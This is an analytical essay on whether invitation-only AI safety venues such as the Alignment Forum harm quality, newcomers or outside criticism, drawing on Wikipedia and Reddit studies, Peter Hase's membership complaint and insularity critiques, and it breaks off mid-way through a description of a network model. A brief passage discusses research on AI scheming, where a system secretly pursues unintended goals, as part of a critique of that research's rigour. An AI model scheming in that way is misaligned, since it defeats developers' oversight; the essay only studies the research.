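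Reviewers knew Wikipedia's policies but not necessarily the subject. One rejected an article for inadequate references, though all of them were medical journals. Its author asked for help on a page for editors interested in medicine, and a new reviewer accepted it within an hour without any changes. An article about an Emmy-winning television show from the 1980s was rejected twice and took 15 months to be accepted.

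The Alignment Forum's administrators know far more about alignment than these reviewers knew about medicine, but the field has grown too broad for one small team. In 2021 an administrator admitted to a possible blind spot about research into the inner workings of neural networks. Much of that work appeared in academic venues that the team did not follow closely, and the administrator thought they might later feel silly about how they had judged it.

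The forum avoids the worst feature of the Wikipedia process because submissions are public on LessWrong while they wait for a decision. An unfinished paper that circulates only in a closed channel is much more like a Wikipedia draft, although the channel's members may be the experts its author needs.

### How Wikipedia lost newcomers

Rejection can also affect what a person does next. *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues, 2012) examined why the number of active editors on the English Wikipedia began to fall after reaching 56,400 in March 2007. One possible explanation was that later arrivals were worse contributors. Good contributors might have joined early, and a site that gets more vandals should reject more edits.

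To test this, the researchers sampled 100 newcomers from each half-year between 2001 and 2011. Volunteers looked at each person's first editing session, without knowing its date, and judged whether the person was trying to help. The share who were trying to help fell from 92.2% in early 2005 to 79.8% in early 2006, then stayed roughly the same. The quality of newcomers therefore stopped falling about a year before the number of active editors began to fall.

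Established editors changed how they treated well-meaning newcomers. In early 2006, 6.1% of these newcomers had an edit undone in their first session, compared with 18.2% a year later. Over the same period, the share still editing at least two months later fell from 25.6% to 11.7%, and it did not recover.

Halfaker and colleagues then checked whether the newcomers whose work was rejected were the ones who left. Among well-meaning newcomers who joined at a similar time and made a similar number of edits, having an edit undone reduced the odds of staying by about 40%, and having work deleted reduced them by about 55%. The effect seemed larger when an editor had used software designed for rejecting edits quickly, though this result was only just statistically significant. People who used Huggle, one of the fastest of these programs, replied to only 7% of newcomers who tried to discuss a rejection,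 while editors who undid edits by hand replied more than half the time.

This evidence is still observational. Volunteers can judge a newcomer's intentions more easily than their ability, and less able newcomers may have been more likely both to have their edits undone and to leave. Over the years, newcomers also became less likely to stay, even after the researchers controlled for rejection, so rejection probably explains only part of the decline.

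Halfaker and colleagues also did not show that Wikipedia got worse. Schneider and colleagues, who were just as worried about newcomers, thought it had kept improving from a reader's point of view. A community can maintain its quality for years while driving away the people who would have replaced its current members, so anyone who judges a barrier by the quality of this year's discussion will miss that loss.

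Wikipedia needs tens of thousands of volunteers for routine work, but a few dozen active researchers can sustain a good technical conversation on a specialist forum. The alignment field is growing, so the Alignment Forum has plenty of candidates to replace those who leave. Many of these candidates do alignment research for a living and will continue whether or not the forum accepts their posts. The Wikipedia finding applies more directly to LessWrong, where newcomers are often unpaid and a first rejection may be their only contact with the field.

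Newcomers to Wikipedia also lost influence over its rules. Editors proposed 217 new policies in 2005, and the community adopted 27. In 2006 it adopted 24 out of 348, and by 2011 there were only 16 proposals. Newer editors, who had the most trouble with the rules, were more likely than veterans to have their changes to existing policies undone. At least one newcomer to the Alignment Forum had more success, since the rejected student's complaint helped bring about the 2021 queue.

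### Reddit communities that grew suddenly

If barriers protect quality, communities without them ought to deteriorate when many strangers arrive. There is a famous story of this happening to Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. Badly behaved newcomers used to arrive each September, when first-year students got internet access. In September 1993 America Online connected its customers, and the newcomers never stopped coming. Stanford University course slides define an "Eternal September" as the permanent destruction of a community's norms by such an influx.

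In *Better When It Was Smaller?*, Lin, Salehi and colleagues studied how online communities change when many newcomers arrive at once. Reddit, which is made up of thousands of discussion communities, used to subscribe every new user to a standard set of them. When it added a community to the set, many people arrived who had not chosen to join it. The researchers analysed more than 45 million comments from ten of these communities.

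Very little got worse after the newcomers arrived. Comments received fewer upvotes for a while, but scores soon returned to their old level or rose above it. Members did not complain more often about low-quality posts, and their language did not become more like that of the rest of Reddit. Upvotes alone would be weak evidence, because newcomers vote too and may like different things. Complaints and language are useful checks, though old members who disliked the change may have left without complaining.

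Kiene, Monroy-Hernández and Hill (2016) reached a similar conclusion in a study of a single community, r/NoSleep, where people share horror stories. According to HackerNoon's *How News Cycles and New Users Shake Up Reddit*, they found that massive growth had caused no major disruption. Because the study was qualitative, it is better evidence that a community can survive an influx of newcomers than of how often communities do.

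All of these communities had rules. In the lecture *Growing Pains*, Bernstein, one of Lin's co-authors, credits their success partly to strong moderation and notes that moderators have to work harder as a community grows. The Reddit studies support Yudkowsky's 2009 advice to moderate actively, but they provide no evidence that a community also needs a list of approved members.

Lin and colleagues did find that as communities grew, members concentrated their activity on a smaller proportion of posts. A community can therefore stay good on average while more of its posts go unnoticed, and unknown authors are probably more likely to be overlooked than famous ones. A restricted forum might give each post a better chance of attention. But if a few members decide what to promote, their favourites may only replace the crowd's.

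The Reddit results probably overstate how well an open alignment forum would cope with newcomers. Newcomers' votes are a reasonable guide to the quality of a horror story, because most people can tell whether it frightened them. But far fewer can tell whether an argument about neural networks is sound, so an influx of new voters would change which posts rise to the top. LessWrong's karma threshold for voting addresses this problem without stopping anyone from writing.

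A sudden rise in users is more likely to disrupt a small community than a large one, according to research by Chan and colleagues that HackerNoon also describes. The communities that Reddit promoted to every new user already had moderators and established habits when the newcomers arrived. The Alignment Forum has a small membership and few active curators, so it would be much less able to absorb a similar influx.

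## Do restricted spaces shut out capable newcomers?

Barriers keep out some people who would have been good contributors. One of them, Peter Hase, has described the experience in detail. He first applied to join the Alignment Forum in 2020, partway through a doctorate on interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. He is the student who complained publicly in spring 2021, before the forum introduced its submission queue.

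### Peter Hase's complaint

Hase heard nothing after his first application, or after a second that gave more detail about his research. By then he was summarising 70 recent interpretability papers with Owen Shen, who was already a member. In December, Shen contacted a moderator he knew, who suggested posting the survey on LessWrong and letting the moderators promote it. Hase and Shen declined because Shen could publish it on the forum himself. Hase's third application also went unanswered.

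A week before the survey came out in April 2021, Shen asked again, and Hase learned only then that people mainly became members by posting on LessWrong. Hase was named on the survey but could not reply to comments on the forum, so Shen handled the replies and corrections. Hase then asked, through Shen, whether the survey had changed anything. A moderator said it had not, and that his work would get as much attention on LessWrong. It turned out that nobody was responsible for admitting members. The moderator promised to raise this with the team, but soon wrote back that they would be too busy for a few weeks.

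Hase wrote that the affair had not troubled him much personally, but he had four concerns about it. One was that the forum had in effect been closed to new people for at least six months, so it had probably excluded some who would have contributed. Another was the reaction of other AI researchers, many of whom already thought the field was on the fringe. According to Hase, candidates for professorships avoided long-term AI safety in their job talks because they expected to lose the offer if they discussed it.

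His other two concerns were about LessWrong. He found it strange to make researchers prove themselves on a site that he and his academic readers associated with rationality, and he had not wanted the survey to appear only there. He also saw a political risk, because LessWrong featured essays by Scott Alexander, a blogger whom *New York Times* coverage had made controversial. If AI safety became a partisan issue, as climate change had, winning support for the research could become harder.

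### Habryka's replies

Oliver Habryka apologised and blamed much of the trouble on poor communication. Shen's contact, Ben Pace, had received the questions over Facebook Messenger and had probably treated them as a chat among friends. Habryka said a message through the site's chat button would usually have got an answer within a day. Hase had never realised the button was for chatting, and Shen had switched it off years earlier. The rule that stopped co-authors from replying to comments was a bug, which Habryka promised to start fixing that night.

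He accepted that the political risk was a "pretty valid concern". The team had discussed it at length when they set up the forum, and had decided the connection with LessWrong was worth the risk. He was unwilling to separate the sites, partly because he had too few staff.

Habryka disputed that the forum was unusually closed. He argued that most academic discussion happens in private, while anyone could comment on LessWrong and get an answer the same day. Hase replied that anyone can submit a paper to a conference, attend it and join the argument. He thought it had been easier to get one of his safety papers into an AI conference than to get his post onto the forum.

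Rohin Shah suggested that they were using "closed" in two senses. He had always thought the forum made research easier for the public to read than academia did. After the exchange, he decided that it was also easier to write for, which he had missed because he had never considered a LessWrong post to be a submission to the forum. If Shah, a curator of the forum, had not seen it that way, an academic who arrived through a link was unlikely to.

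Hase also asked whether his record was good enough for membership. Habryka said the team had considered it and decided it was not, though he thought the survey was great. Hase would probably need more papers closely related to alignment, or excellent references.

### A subject the curators did not follow

In the same discussion, Habryka admitted he might have a blind spot about interpretability research, much of which appeared in academic venues. People working on the abstract theory of agents had fewer outlets, and he saw more of their work. He had recently come to see interpretability as more important, and he thought the forum's policy might change.

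A blind spot shared by every curator matters more than an ordinary mistake about one applicant. Suppose three curators each overlook 40% of good posts, independently of one another. All three will miss only about 6%, so most good authors get through eventually. But if none of the three follows a particular subject, they will miss every good post about it, no matter how often its authors try. The overall figures can still look healthy, because if that subject accounts for a tenth of all good posts, the curators will still let in about 84% of good work.

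In Hase's case, a member posted the survey to the forum, but readers could not question one of its two authors there. Interpretability later became one of the field's most popular subjects. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, published in December 2025, describes a surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the procedures a network has learned. Academics complained that newcomers to the subject ignored mainstream venues and kept reinventing existing methods. A survey of the academic literature, with an author on hand to answer questions, might have helped prevent this.

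The forum's advice to beginners had a similar gap. One person who became interested in alignment in late 2021 took the reading list in the AI Alignment Forum's FAQ literally and began with the first item, MIRI's *Embedded Agency*. They found it a confusing introduction and did not realise at first that anything outside the four recommended series was important to read. Another reader later pointed out that the list had nothing on interpretability.

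The forum opened its queue and published a clearer FAQ within a few months of Hase's complaint. Hase had also asked for acceptance rates or examples of a sufficient track record. The FAQ includes neither, so candidates still can't tell how close they are to being accepted.

### Criteria that nobody states

A single mishandled application could be an accident, but a hierarchy forms when the same people keep getting an advantage. This can happen if gatekeepers don't state their criteria, rely on people they already know, or give established members powers that help them stay ahead.

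Hase observed that Habryka actually required a long record of good alignment work and the team's trust, a stricter standard than anything on the application form. One newly approved member did not know why they had got in, and asked a moderator because other people wanted to know. When criteria are this vague, candidates have to learn them from insiders. Hase learned how membership worked because his co-author knew a moderator, and somebody without such a contact might have kept filling in the form.

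Moderators and users can also disagree about whether a standard has been explained. During the dispute over LessWrong's rate limits, one user complained that nobody had told him his comments were more trouble than they were worth. Habryka produced private messages in which the moderators had told him that most readers did not find his comments helpful enough. This evidence convinced another user, who had asked for it. The first user said he had not understood the messages that way, and that many people on the site needed to be told such things explicitly.

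Academic venues have unwritten rules too. Shah pointed out that even when conferences hide authors' names from reviewers, authors must in practice follow the field's norms, many of which have little to do with quality and are known only to academics. LessWrong is more explicit than most journals about what it rejects, since it publishes the rejected posts.

Employers have also become more open about what they want. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that these organizations look for people who can work independently, care deeply about AI risk and have a strong track record. A few impressive projects can be enough, which is encouraging for people without a famous employer or university. They still have to get a busy person to look at the projects, though.

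### Relying on people one already knows

Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been choosing people for his new team, Dovetail, told Transformer that acquaintances have an advantage because he can just message them. When a stranger applies, he said, his reaction is "Well, now I have to vet you."

He has a point, because checking a stranger's work takes hours that a small team may not have. But if vetting a stranger takes ten hours and vetting a friend takes one, the stranger has to look considerably better on paper to be worth the time. The same acquaintances may also help a candidate more than once. Transformer reports that a small circle of donors funds many of the field's nonprofits and training programmes, and that researchers, funders and company staff are often friends, former colleagues or partners. The largest of these donors, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy),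 is also Transformer's main funder.

Some organisations deliberately search their networks for candidates. *Building a high talent density organization*, a set of hiring recommendations for the nonprofit SaferAI, argues that the best candidates often don't answer advertisements. It advises going through employees' contacts and getting names from training programmes such as MATS, which pairs early-career researchers with mentors. The second approach reaches people no employee knows, but only if a programme has already accepted them. According to Transformer, applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, and its admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's.

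*The Cost of a Closed Loop* is an angry account of selection by referral, written by a pseudonymous AI product designer who works on projects that combine AI safety with animal welfare. One organisation rejected the designer three times in nine months, but its fundraising material described a product the designer had built, and it then asked the designer to volunteer as a graphic designer. An introductory course series rejected the designer twice, while people with similar backgrounds who had started at the same time were invited to teach and mentor. Another programme reversed its rejection without explanation after the designer asked for feedback.

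The designer blames referrals, and asks what they do to a movement that is 70% male if three out of four people refer candidates of their own gender. If everyone makes one referral, 60% of the referrals go to men (three quarters of those made by men, plus a quarter of those made by women), which is less than men's share of the movement. On the designer's own figures, then, referrals cannot explain why another organisation had only two women among 31 technical staff, though men in a mostly male field may favour men more strongly than those figures assume. The shortage may begin earlier, with who trains or applies for technical work. The essay doesn't name the organisations, so nobody can ask them for their side.

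Selection would be harsh even if personal connections played no part. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and concluded that there are too few senior researchers to supervise junior ones, so organisations hire very selectively and promising candidates cannot get in. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, which reviews about three years of writing on the subject, likewise finds plenty of young technical researchers but too few people to mentor them. When places are this scarce, personal connections may largely determine which capable people get them, but the number who miss out depends more on the number of mentors.

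Hase's experience also shows that knowing people is not always enough. One of his co-authors was a member and he could reach a moderator indirectly, but the forum still turned him down. Habryka thought the informal approach had slowed things down. But he said that great references might have changed the decision, and a researcher from outside the community would find those harder to get.

### Powers that build up

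Alignment Forum members' promotions and votes influence who is invited next. If members tend to notice work by people they know or work like their own, the process will favor newcomers who know current members or do similar work, even if nobody intends it.

In practice, members' powers were less evenly spread, and often less important, than the rules suggest. Most members rarely promoted anything, so they had little say over who else got in. Non-members' work could still reach the forum, so the main advantage of membership was that members could answer colleagues directly and didn't have to wait for approval.

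On LessWrong, karma lets users vote and frees them from rate limits, and in-person contact may help people earn it. In November 2025, Lightcone ran Inkhaven, a residency for which 41 writers paid to spend a month at its Berkeley venue and publish a post every day. According to Lightcone's fundraising appeal, the residents wrote 212 of the 748 posts on LessWrong that month. Their posts averaged 50 karma, compared with 27.8 for all other posts, and took 11 of the top 20 places. A resident's post was about three times as likely as another post to reach the top 20.

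Lightcone considered this a sign of quality, and it may well have been, since the participants were keen writers with a month to concentrate. They also had each other and the site's staff to read their drafts, and perhaps to upvote the results. The figures cannot separate these effects. Either way, a newcomer who could not afford the fee or take a month off work had to compete without that help.

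### Accounts from rejected newcomers

Several newcomers have written about being turned away from LessWrong, usually without enough detail to judge whether the moderators were wrong. *A Constructive Newcomer’s Reflection on LessWrong’s AI-Writing Policy* reports that its author's first post was rejected mainly because it resembled AI-generated text. The rejected post drew on human emotion to suggest mechanisms inside transformers, the type of neural network behind chatbots. The author worries that moderators may dismiss good ideas because of polished prose, but never says whether an AI helped write the post. LessWrong did not allow first-time authors to use such help.

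In another case, moderators removed a non-native English speaker's comment on why people idealise foreign cultures, judging it AI-generated. The commenter had asked a language model to check the grammar. Another non-native speaker read the comment, found it perfectly normal and "quite smart", and advised the commenter to ignore the incident unless it kept happening. This looks like a false rejection, though one sympathetic reader's opinion isn't enough to be sure.

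A third newcomer proposed a way to measure alignment. According to the newcomer, the post was first judged too simple and then, after a rewrite, too complex. A moderator then declined to read it in detail and did not expect to approve any version as a first post. The newcomer complained in an open thread and was banned. When the newcomer complained again on the EA Forum, a reader who had skimmed the rejected post called it scattered and very hard to follow, which supports the moderators' decision. But the newcomer thanked the reader for the honest criticism and said that similar feedback from LessWrong would have led to a simpler version.

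None of these people is known to have been a capable researcher who then gave up on alignment. The closest case is a second-hand account from Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, in an exchange with Habryka reproduced in *Arguing about LessWrong's engagement with external academic*. While Hadfield-Menell was a graduate student, an economist published an alignment paper on what would follow from certain assumptions and posted about it on LessWrong. Hadfield-Menell recalled that commenters only attacked the assumptions, and that the economist asked him what the point of taking part was. As far as Hadfield-Menell knows, the economist never worked on alignment again.

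Habryka asked for a link so that people could judge for themselves. Hadfield-Menell would not identify the economist, and Habryka concluded that the story was probably misleading, because he considered LessWrong's readers unusually good at telling a conditional claim from a factual one. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. If Hadfield-Menell is, though, the economist's post got through and the replies drove him away, which means a site can lose a capable newcomer without rejecting anything.

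### Routes that worked

Other people who could not get in published on LessWrong instead. *Research Without Permission* describes unsuccessful applications for research fellowships and for jobs at FAR.AI, Anthropic and OpenAI. Some of the organisations never replied. Its writer kept working on an idea called relational alignment, found that each application had made it clearer, and wrote about it on LessWrong. This shows that someone without a position can still reach readers in the field, but not that reaching them leads to a job.

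LessWrong and the Alignment Forum evidently helped some people. One full-time alignment researcher, who started in 2021, wrote in a comment on Lightcone's 2025 appeal that they would not have made "a fraction as much progress" without the two sites.

Broader evidence comes from Open Philanthropy, which asked about 200 people in 2020 and about 350 in 2023 what had influenced their careers. Eli Rose, who worked on its grants to Lightcone, thought the answers were good evidence that the two sites had had a large effect on people in AI safety. Rose also explained that the surveys provided little evidence about whether the sites had done harm, because Open Philanthropy had mainly invited people who were already doing promising work, and anyone the sites had put off was unlikely to be asked.

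Courses and fellowships are another way in. For *Survey results* (2025), 80,000 Hours asked 38 leaders of organisations working on advanced AI how newcomers could best gain skills. They mentioned BlueDot's courses most often, followed by the Talos Fellowship and MATS. These are opinions about training, and the survey didn't track how many trainees went on to find research posts.

Most of these programmes suit people early in their careers better than experienced people. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports that 13 people with an average of 15 years' experience, in fields such as law, policy and technology, found entering AI safety the most complicated career change they had made. They were not trying to join a forum, and some of the difficulty may come with any move into a new field. But the field's good supply of young researchers does not show that experienced outsiders can enter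 as easily.

### How many people gave up?

Nobody knows how many capable people restricted spaces have put off. LessWrong's log preserves many of its rejected posts, and in *Rejected Content Section* the moderators acknowledge that they can be wrong and often disagree with each other. The log does not show what the rejected writers did next.

Researchers could use the log to sample first posts that LessWrong rejected in 2023, ask specialists to grade them alongside accepted posts without knowing which were which, and look up what the rejected authors have published since. Such a study would still miss people who never submitted anything.

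## Do restricted spaces weaken outside criticism?

Unlike capable newcomers, who usually want to join the field, outside critics may care more about whether alignment researchers read their objections and respond. People inside and outside AI safety think the field is too insular to respond well to outside criticism. Some blame closed spaces, while others blame where researchers publish, who funds them, or how few people they talk to.

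### The charge of insularity

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton observed the AI safety community's forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions to study its own ways of producing knowledge, and published the results in 2024. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises their findings as close-knit networks, shared jargon, heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and a risk that everyone would come to think alike. According to a talk announcement from Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, the community's members work throughout industry, academia and policy organisations, so its ideas influence the global debate about AI.

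In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed said that people post research on web forums without peer review and build on each other's work very quickly because they think the problem is urgent. An error could then spread through several later posts before anyone outside had examined the first. This can happen even on an open forum, since it depends more on speed and shared assumptions than on an invitation list. Ahmed is a critic of the community and described many of its fears as speculative, but most of its forums are public, so anyone can check the description of how they work.

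Some insiders agree. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. When asked about the field's mistakes, eight said it was too insular. Two of them thought researchers had been too quick to dismiss AI ethicists, who study harms such as discrimination. Others wanted more contact with academia, more respect for other disciplines or less use of off-putting jargon.

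These numbers don't measure how common the view is. McLean chose people partly for their range of opinions and asked them specifically about mistakes. Those who didn't mention insularity may still have thought it a problem. Nobody from MIRI was available, although several interviewees criticised it. All 17 took the possibility of an AI catastrophe at least somewhat seriously, so none of them was an outsider in that respect.

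Gillian Hadfield, one of the interviewees, said that many technical researchers assume there is a fixed set of "human values" for a machine to learn, while social scientists would say that norms come from how people respond to one another, and that they change. For example, a sign requiring masks may stay up after everyone knows the rule has lapsed. If Hadfield is right, some researchers have misunderstood the problem they are trying to solve, and more discussion among people who share the misunderstanding is unlikely to reveal it.

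Ajeya Cotra told McLean that keeping results secret is a sign that they are not very good, because secret work gets little feedback from people with other perspectives and researchers with impressive results would be tempted to share them. The feedback argument is stronger, since MIRI had decided in advance to withhold even impressive results.

Four interviewees thought that too many people in the field adopt the views of a few leaders. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, disputed a claim in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* that an AI trained with rewards will come to seek reward for its own sake. Turner thought this might turn out to be true of some systems but was wrong as a general rule. The example also shows that insiders challenge influential arguments.

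In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) criticised research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. They compared it with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. They argued that the ape researchers saw too many human traits in the animals, relied too heavily on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory. They also warned of groupthink, because "a small set of overlapping authors" from a tight-knit community wrote most of the papers on scheming (quoted in Transformer).

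Summerfield and colleagues worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and they wanted researchers to keep studying scheming, but more rigorously. Their warning is a reason to check the results, but it doesn't show that any of them are wrong. People's expectations about scheming may lead them to read too much into ambiguous behaviour or to explain away clear cases. Outsiders can read the papers, but they can't always repeat the experiments, because companies keep their best models closed.

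Companies also decide which research their critics see. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff checked papers before publication, mostly for how they would look. Some researchers avoided projects they did not expect to pass this review, which left outside critics with no paper to assess.

Transformer's December 2025 article argues that insularity makes researchers concentrate on a few ideas. It cites the boom in mechanistic interpretability. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called the boom misguided and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. The same week, Google DeepMind announced that it was pulling back from some of its interpretability work. So people inside the field can turn away from a popular approach, though in this case many newcomers had already followed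 it.

In April 2026 Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* extended the complaint to the general public. It argued that for years researchers mostly talked privately with executives and policymakers, partly because they feared that public attention would start a race to build superintelligence. That fear had some basis, since Bostrom's bestseller helped inspire the founding of OpenAI. Alex McCoy, of the advocacy group Humans First, warned that Congress would act on AI anyway and would listen to whichever organised groups turned up. The commentator Anton Leicht feared that a popular movement would drop extinction risk for more popular causes and waste the experts' credibility.

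McCoy and Leicht were arguing about political influence, not technical criticism. Someone worried about losing a job to AI has a right to be heard on AI policy even if they have no view on a proof posted to the Alignment Forum. Keeping the public out of a policy meeting is therefore much harder to defend than keeping it out of a technical discussion.

### Why some researchers avoid academic venues

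The machine learning professor David Krueger (2023) made a more specific complaint in *Publish or perish*. He recounts conversations in which he urged safety researchers outside universities to publish at machine learning conferences. They told him that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. When he pointed out that strangers might have valuable expertise, they said they didn't know how to write such papers, and then that nobody had the time or wanted to.

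Krueger reflected "cynically" that not publishing is a good way to build a moat around one's research. Anyone who wants to work on the subject has to talk to the people who started it, he argued, and better-qualified rivals don't get the chance to discredit their work. He said he was describing incentives, not accusing anyone of bad motives.

Several LessWrong readers rejected the idea of a moat. One pointed out that anyone can follow a link to the Alignment Forum, whereas many journals charge for access. Another suggested that researchers may avoid writing for conferences because it isn't worth the time, or because they find it boring and so exaggerate the effort. Krueger replied that people could create a moat without intending to.

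The reader was right about access, but people who can read a text may still be unable to criticise it. One commenter showed LessWrong articles to people working in machine learning. Some had never heard of the author and assumed there was a reason for that. Others found too little code or mathematics in the articles to be able to say even that the argument was wrong. Another commenter, who had moved from academia into mainstream machine learning research, often found work on LessWrong harder to understand than academic papers.

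Academic publishing doesn't guarantee useful criticism either. A researcher who had worked on alignment full-time for two years without publishing a peer-reviewed paper about it defended that choice in the discussion. This researcher had reached many neuroscientists through blog posts and conversations, and was sometimes the first person to read a neuroscientist's paper closely, apart from the referees and the author's collaborators. Another participant replied that few people make so much effort to meet outsiders, and that most would do better with a formal paper. Publishing also takes time. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a very long time in AI.

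Academics can also overlook work that is open to them. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of the peer-reviewed literature, leaves out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum while acknowledging that they are central platforms for some communities. This exclusion gave the review a clear standard of quality, but academics who relied on it would not learn what people on the forums had argued and so could not point out errors in those arguments.

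### Safety and ethics researchers

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2026), Roytburg and Miller measured the separation between AI safety and AI ethics researchers, who both publish at academic conferences. They used keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on either subject from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They labelled each author by the keywords in that author's papers and examined who had written with whom.

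Among authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of co-authorship links were within safety or within ethics. The separate figures are lower, 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics, because a link between the two fields counts against both but only once in the total. Chains of up to five co-authorship links connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, fewer than the 21.5% connected when Roytburg and Miller assigned the field labels at random.

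Anyone can submit a paper to these conferences, and the study excluded forum posts. Invitation-only spaces therefore can't fully explain the divide, though they may add to it by introducing safety researchers mainly to one another. Roytburg and Miller attribute the divide to separate conferences, funders and university departments, and to two long-running disagreements. Many ethicists think that talk of extinction distracts from people AI is already harming, while many engineers think that ethicists' recommendations are too vague to build into a system.

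The 83.1% figure may overstate the divide. Each author's label comes from the same papers as their co-authorship links. Two people who write a safety paper together both become more likely to count as safety researchers, so their labels tend to match. More than half of the authors in the network (2,328 of 4,564) had used keywords from both fields. The study also doesn't compare these fields with other neighbouring fields, whose members presumably work mostly with their own colleagues too.

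According to the study's abstract, 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between safety and ethics. The detailed results cover authors instead of papers, and the best-connected 5% lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains between the two fields. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the field labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. A few very well-connected people would link most of this network however its members were divided, so the result is weak evidence that the links between safety and ethics are unusually fragile.

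Co-authorship is also a poor measure of criticism, because people seldom write papers with those whose assumptions they reject. An ethicist who reads a safety paper closely and publishes a rebuttal does not appear in this co-authorship network as a link between the fields.

### What effective criticism requires

The philosopher Helen Longino proposed four conditions under which criticism can improve a community's beliefs. The community needs public places for criticism, and it must change its views in response to good objections. Critics and defenders need some shared standards to appeal to. Finally, status and power should not decide whose arguments count, although expertise may. The table applies these conditions to the field's public and closed spaces.

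| Condition | Alignment Forum and LessWrong | Closed workshops and channels |
|---|---|---|
| Public places for criticism | Yes, in LessWrong's comments | Only if participants publish |
| Response to criticism | Many replies, of uneven quality | Outsiders usually cannot tell |
| Shared standards | Partly: there are written rules, but moderators expect familiarity with the site's own literature | Depend on whom the organisers invite |
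| Equality, apart from expertise | Partly: anyone can argue, but newcomers cannot vote until they earn karma | Only among those invited |

Defenders of the Alignment Forum have a good case on the first condition. A reader who finds a mistake in a post can usually point it out on LessWrong, where others will see the objection below the post. Correcting a journal article may require writing another article, which many readers of the original will never see. Even Transformer credits the two sites with detailed, good-faith and fast discussions that are rare in traditional venues. But an outsider's comment may never reach the Alignment Forum, so a specialist who reads only the forum can miss the best objection.

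It is harder to judge how well the community responds. Dylan Hadfield-Menell's argument with Oliver Habryka began with the story of the discouraged economist, then moved on to a case that both could discuss openly. In 2016 Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues had published cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a model in which a robot tries to satisfy a person's preferences without knowing them at first. He intended it as a precise language for describing alignment problems, and complained that people from the LessWrong community kept attacking it as a failed solution.

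Habryka answered that LessWrong had more than 100 posts and 500 comments about CIRL, and that he had spent over 50 hours on it himself. He thought people were responding to Hadfield-Menell's co-author Stuart Russell, who had made much bigger claims for the idea in public. Habryka also pointed out that Hadfield-Menell had never tried to clear up the confusion on LessWrong. Lawrence Chan, who knew both communities, agreed that LessWrong had discussed CIRL a lot, but he did not think the discussion had been good or charitable. He guessed that the typical commenter had not read the paper. He added that academic reviewers had misunderstood related papers in the same way.

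A community can discuss an outsider's idea for years without addressing what its author meant. The forum's restrictions did not silence Hadfield-Menell, since he could have posted a correction on LessWrong. But he had already explained the idea to many people in person and expected more of the same. Open comments also don't ensure that someone will do the work of connecting an idea to readers' interests. Chan thought that about 25 hours of such work by someone like himself, applying CIRL to methods that LessWrong's readers cared about, could have substantially improved the conversation.

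Another defence is that much outside criticism repeats points the community has already answered, which is one reason LessWrong's moderators reject some of it. But the people who judge whether an answer is good enough often already accept it. Transformer lists claims that it says LessWrong has endorsed without enough support, such as that AI systems will be "rational agents". Krueger wrote that such claims led some established researchers to see the site's users as overconfident beginners.

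When several experts independently raise the same objection, they may all have missed the community's answer, or the answer may convince only people who share its assumptions. The community could find out which by showing the experts the answer and asking whether it changed their minds. Rejecting their posts with a link to the standard reading doesn't settle this unless somebody follows up.

### Not hearing critics and not trusting them

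The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes epistemic bubbles from echo chambers. People in a bubble do not hear certain views, perhaps only because their friends all read the same things. People in an echo chamber may hear those views often, but they have learned to distrust anyone who holds them. A good argument from outside can burst a bubble, but in an echo chamber it may have no effect, or even strengthen the members' beliefs if their leaders have warned them to expect such attacks.

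An invitation-only space can easily create a bubble. The researchers who told Krueger that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to may well have been in one. Under his post, an outside reader complained that people on LessWrong were applying the mathematics of complex systems to language models as though the idea were new. Bubbles of this kind are fairly easy to fix, because someone only has to point out the missing work and the others have to read it.

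There is less evidence of an echo chamber. Holly Elmore, who founded the American branch of the campaign group PauseAI, told McLean that she suspected the field's insularity was deliberate. She remembered people in AI safety complaining that too many stupid or irrational newcomers were arriving and that the field was less fun than before. But nearly half of McLean's interviewees criticised the insularity themselves, and MIRI published long debates with people who disagreed with it, though most of them already took the dangers of AI seriously. The community may trust its own dissenters but still distrust people who reject its premises.

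Outsiders distrust the field too. Naomi Saphra, an academic interpretability researcher, compared their attitude to suspicion of someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". The machine learning researchers who dismissed an author they had never heard of were relying on reputation to save time, much as Alex Altair does when he prefers applicants he knows. Letting them join the Alignment Forum would not have made them trust the post, but a formal paper might have, because it would have come with signs of quality they already recognised.

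### Does a young field need shelter?

A new idea may need some protection from criticism. If its first supporters have to defend their premises in every conversation, they may never develop it enough to learn whether it works. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics had dismissed alignment as "very fringe". If alignment researchers had tried to convince them first, they might have had little time left for the research itself.

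*Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) describes a mathematical model that the philosopher Kevin Zollman used to study a related question. In the model, a group of scientists must choose between two options whose results depend on chance. Option A succeeds half the time. Option B succeeds slightly more often, but the scientists don't know this and start with random opinions. In each round, each scientist tries the option they think is better, shares the results with the colleagues they are connected to, and updates their beliefs.

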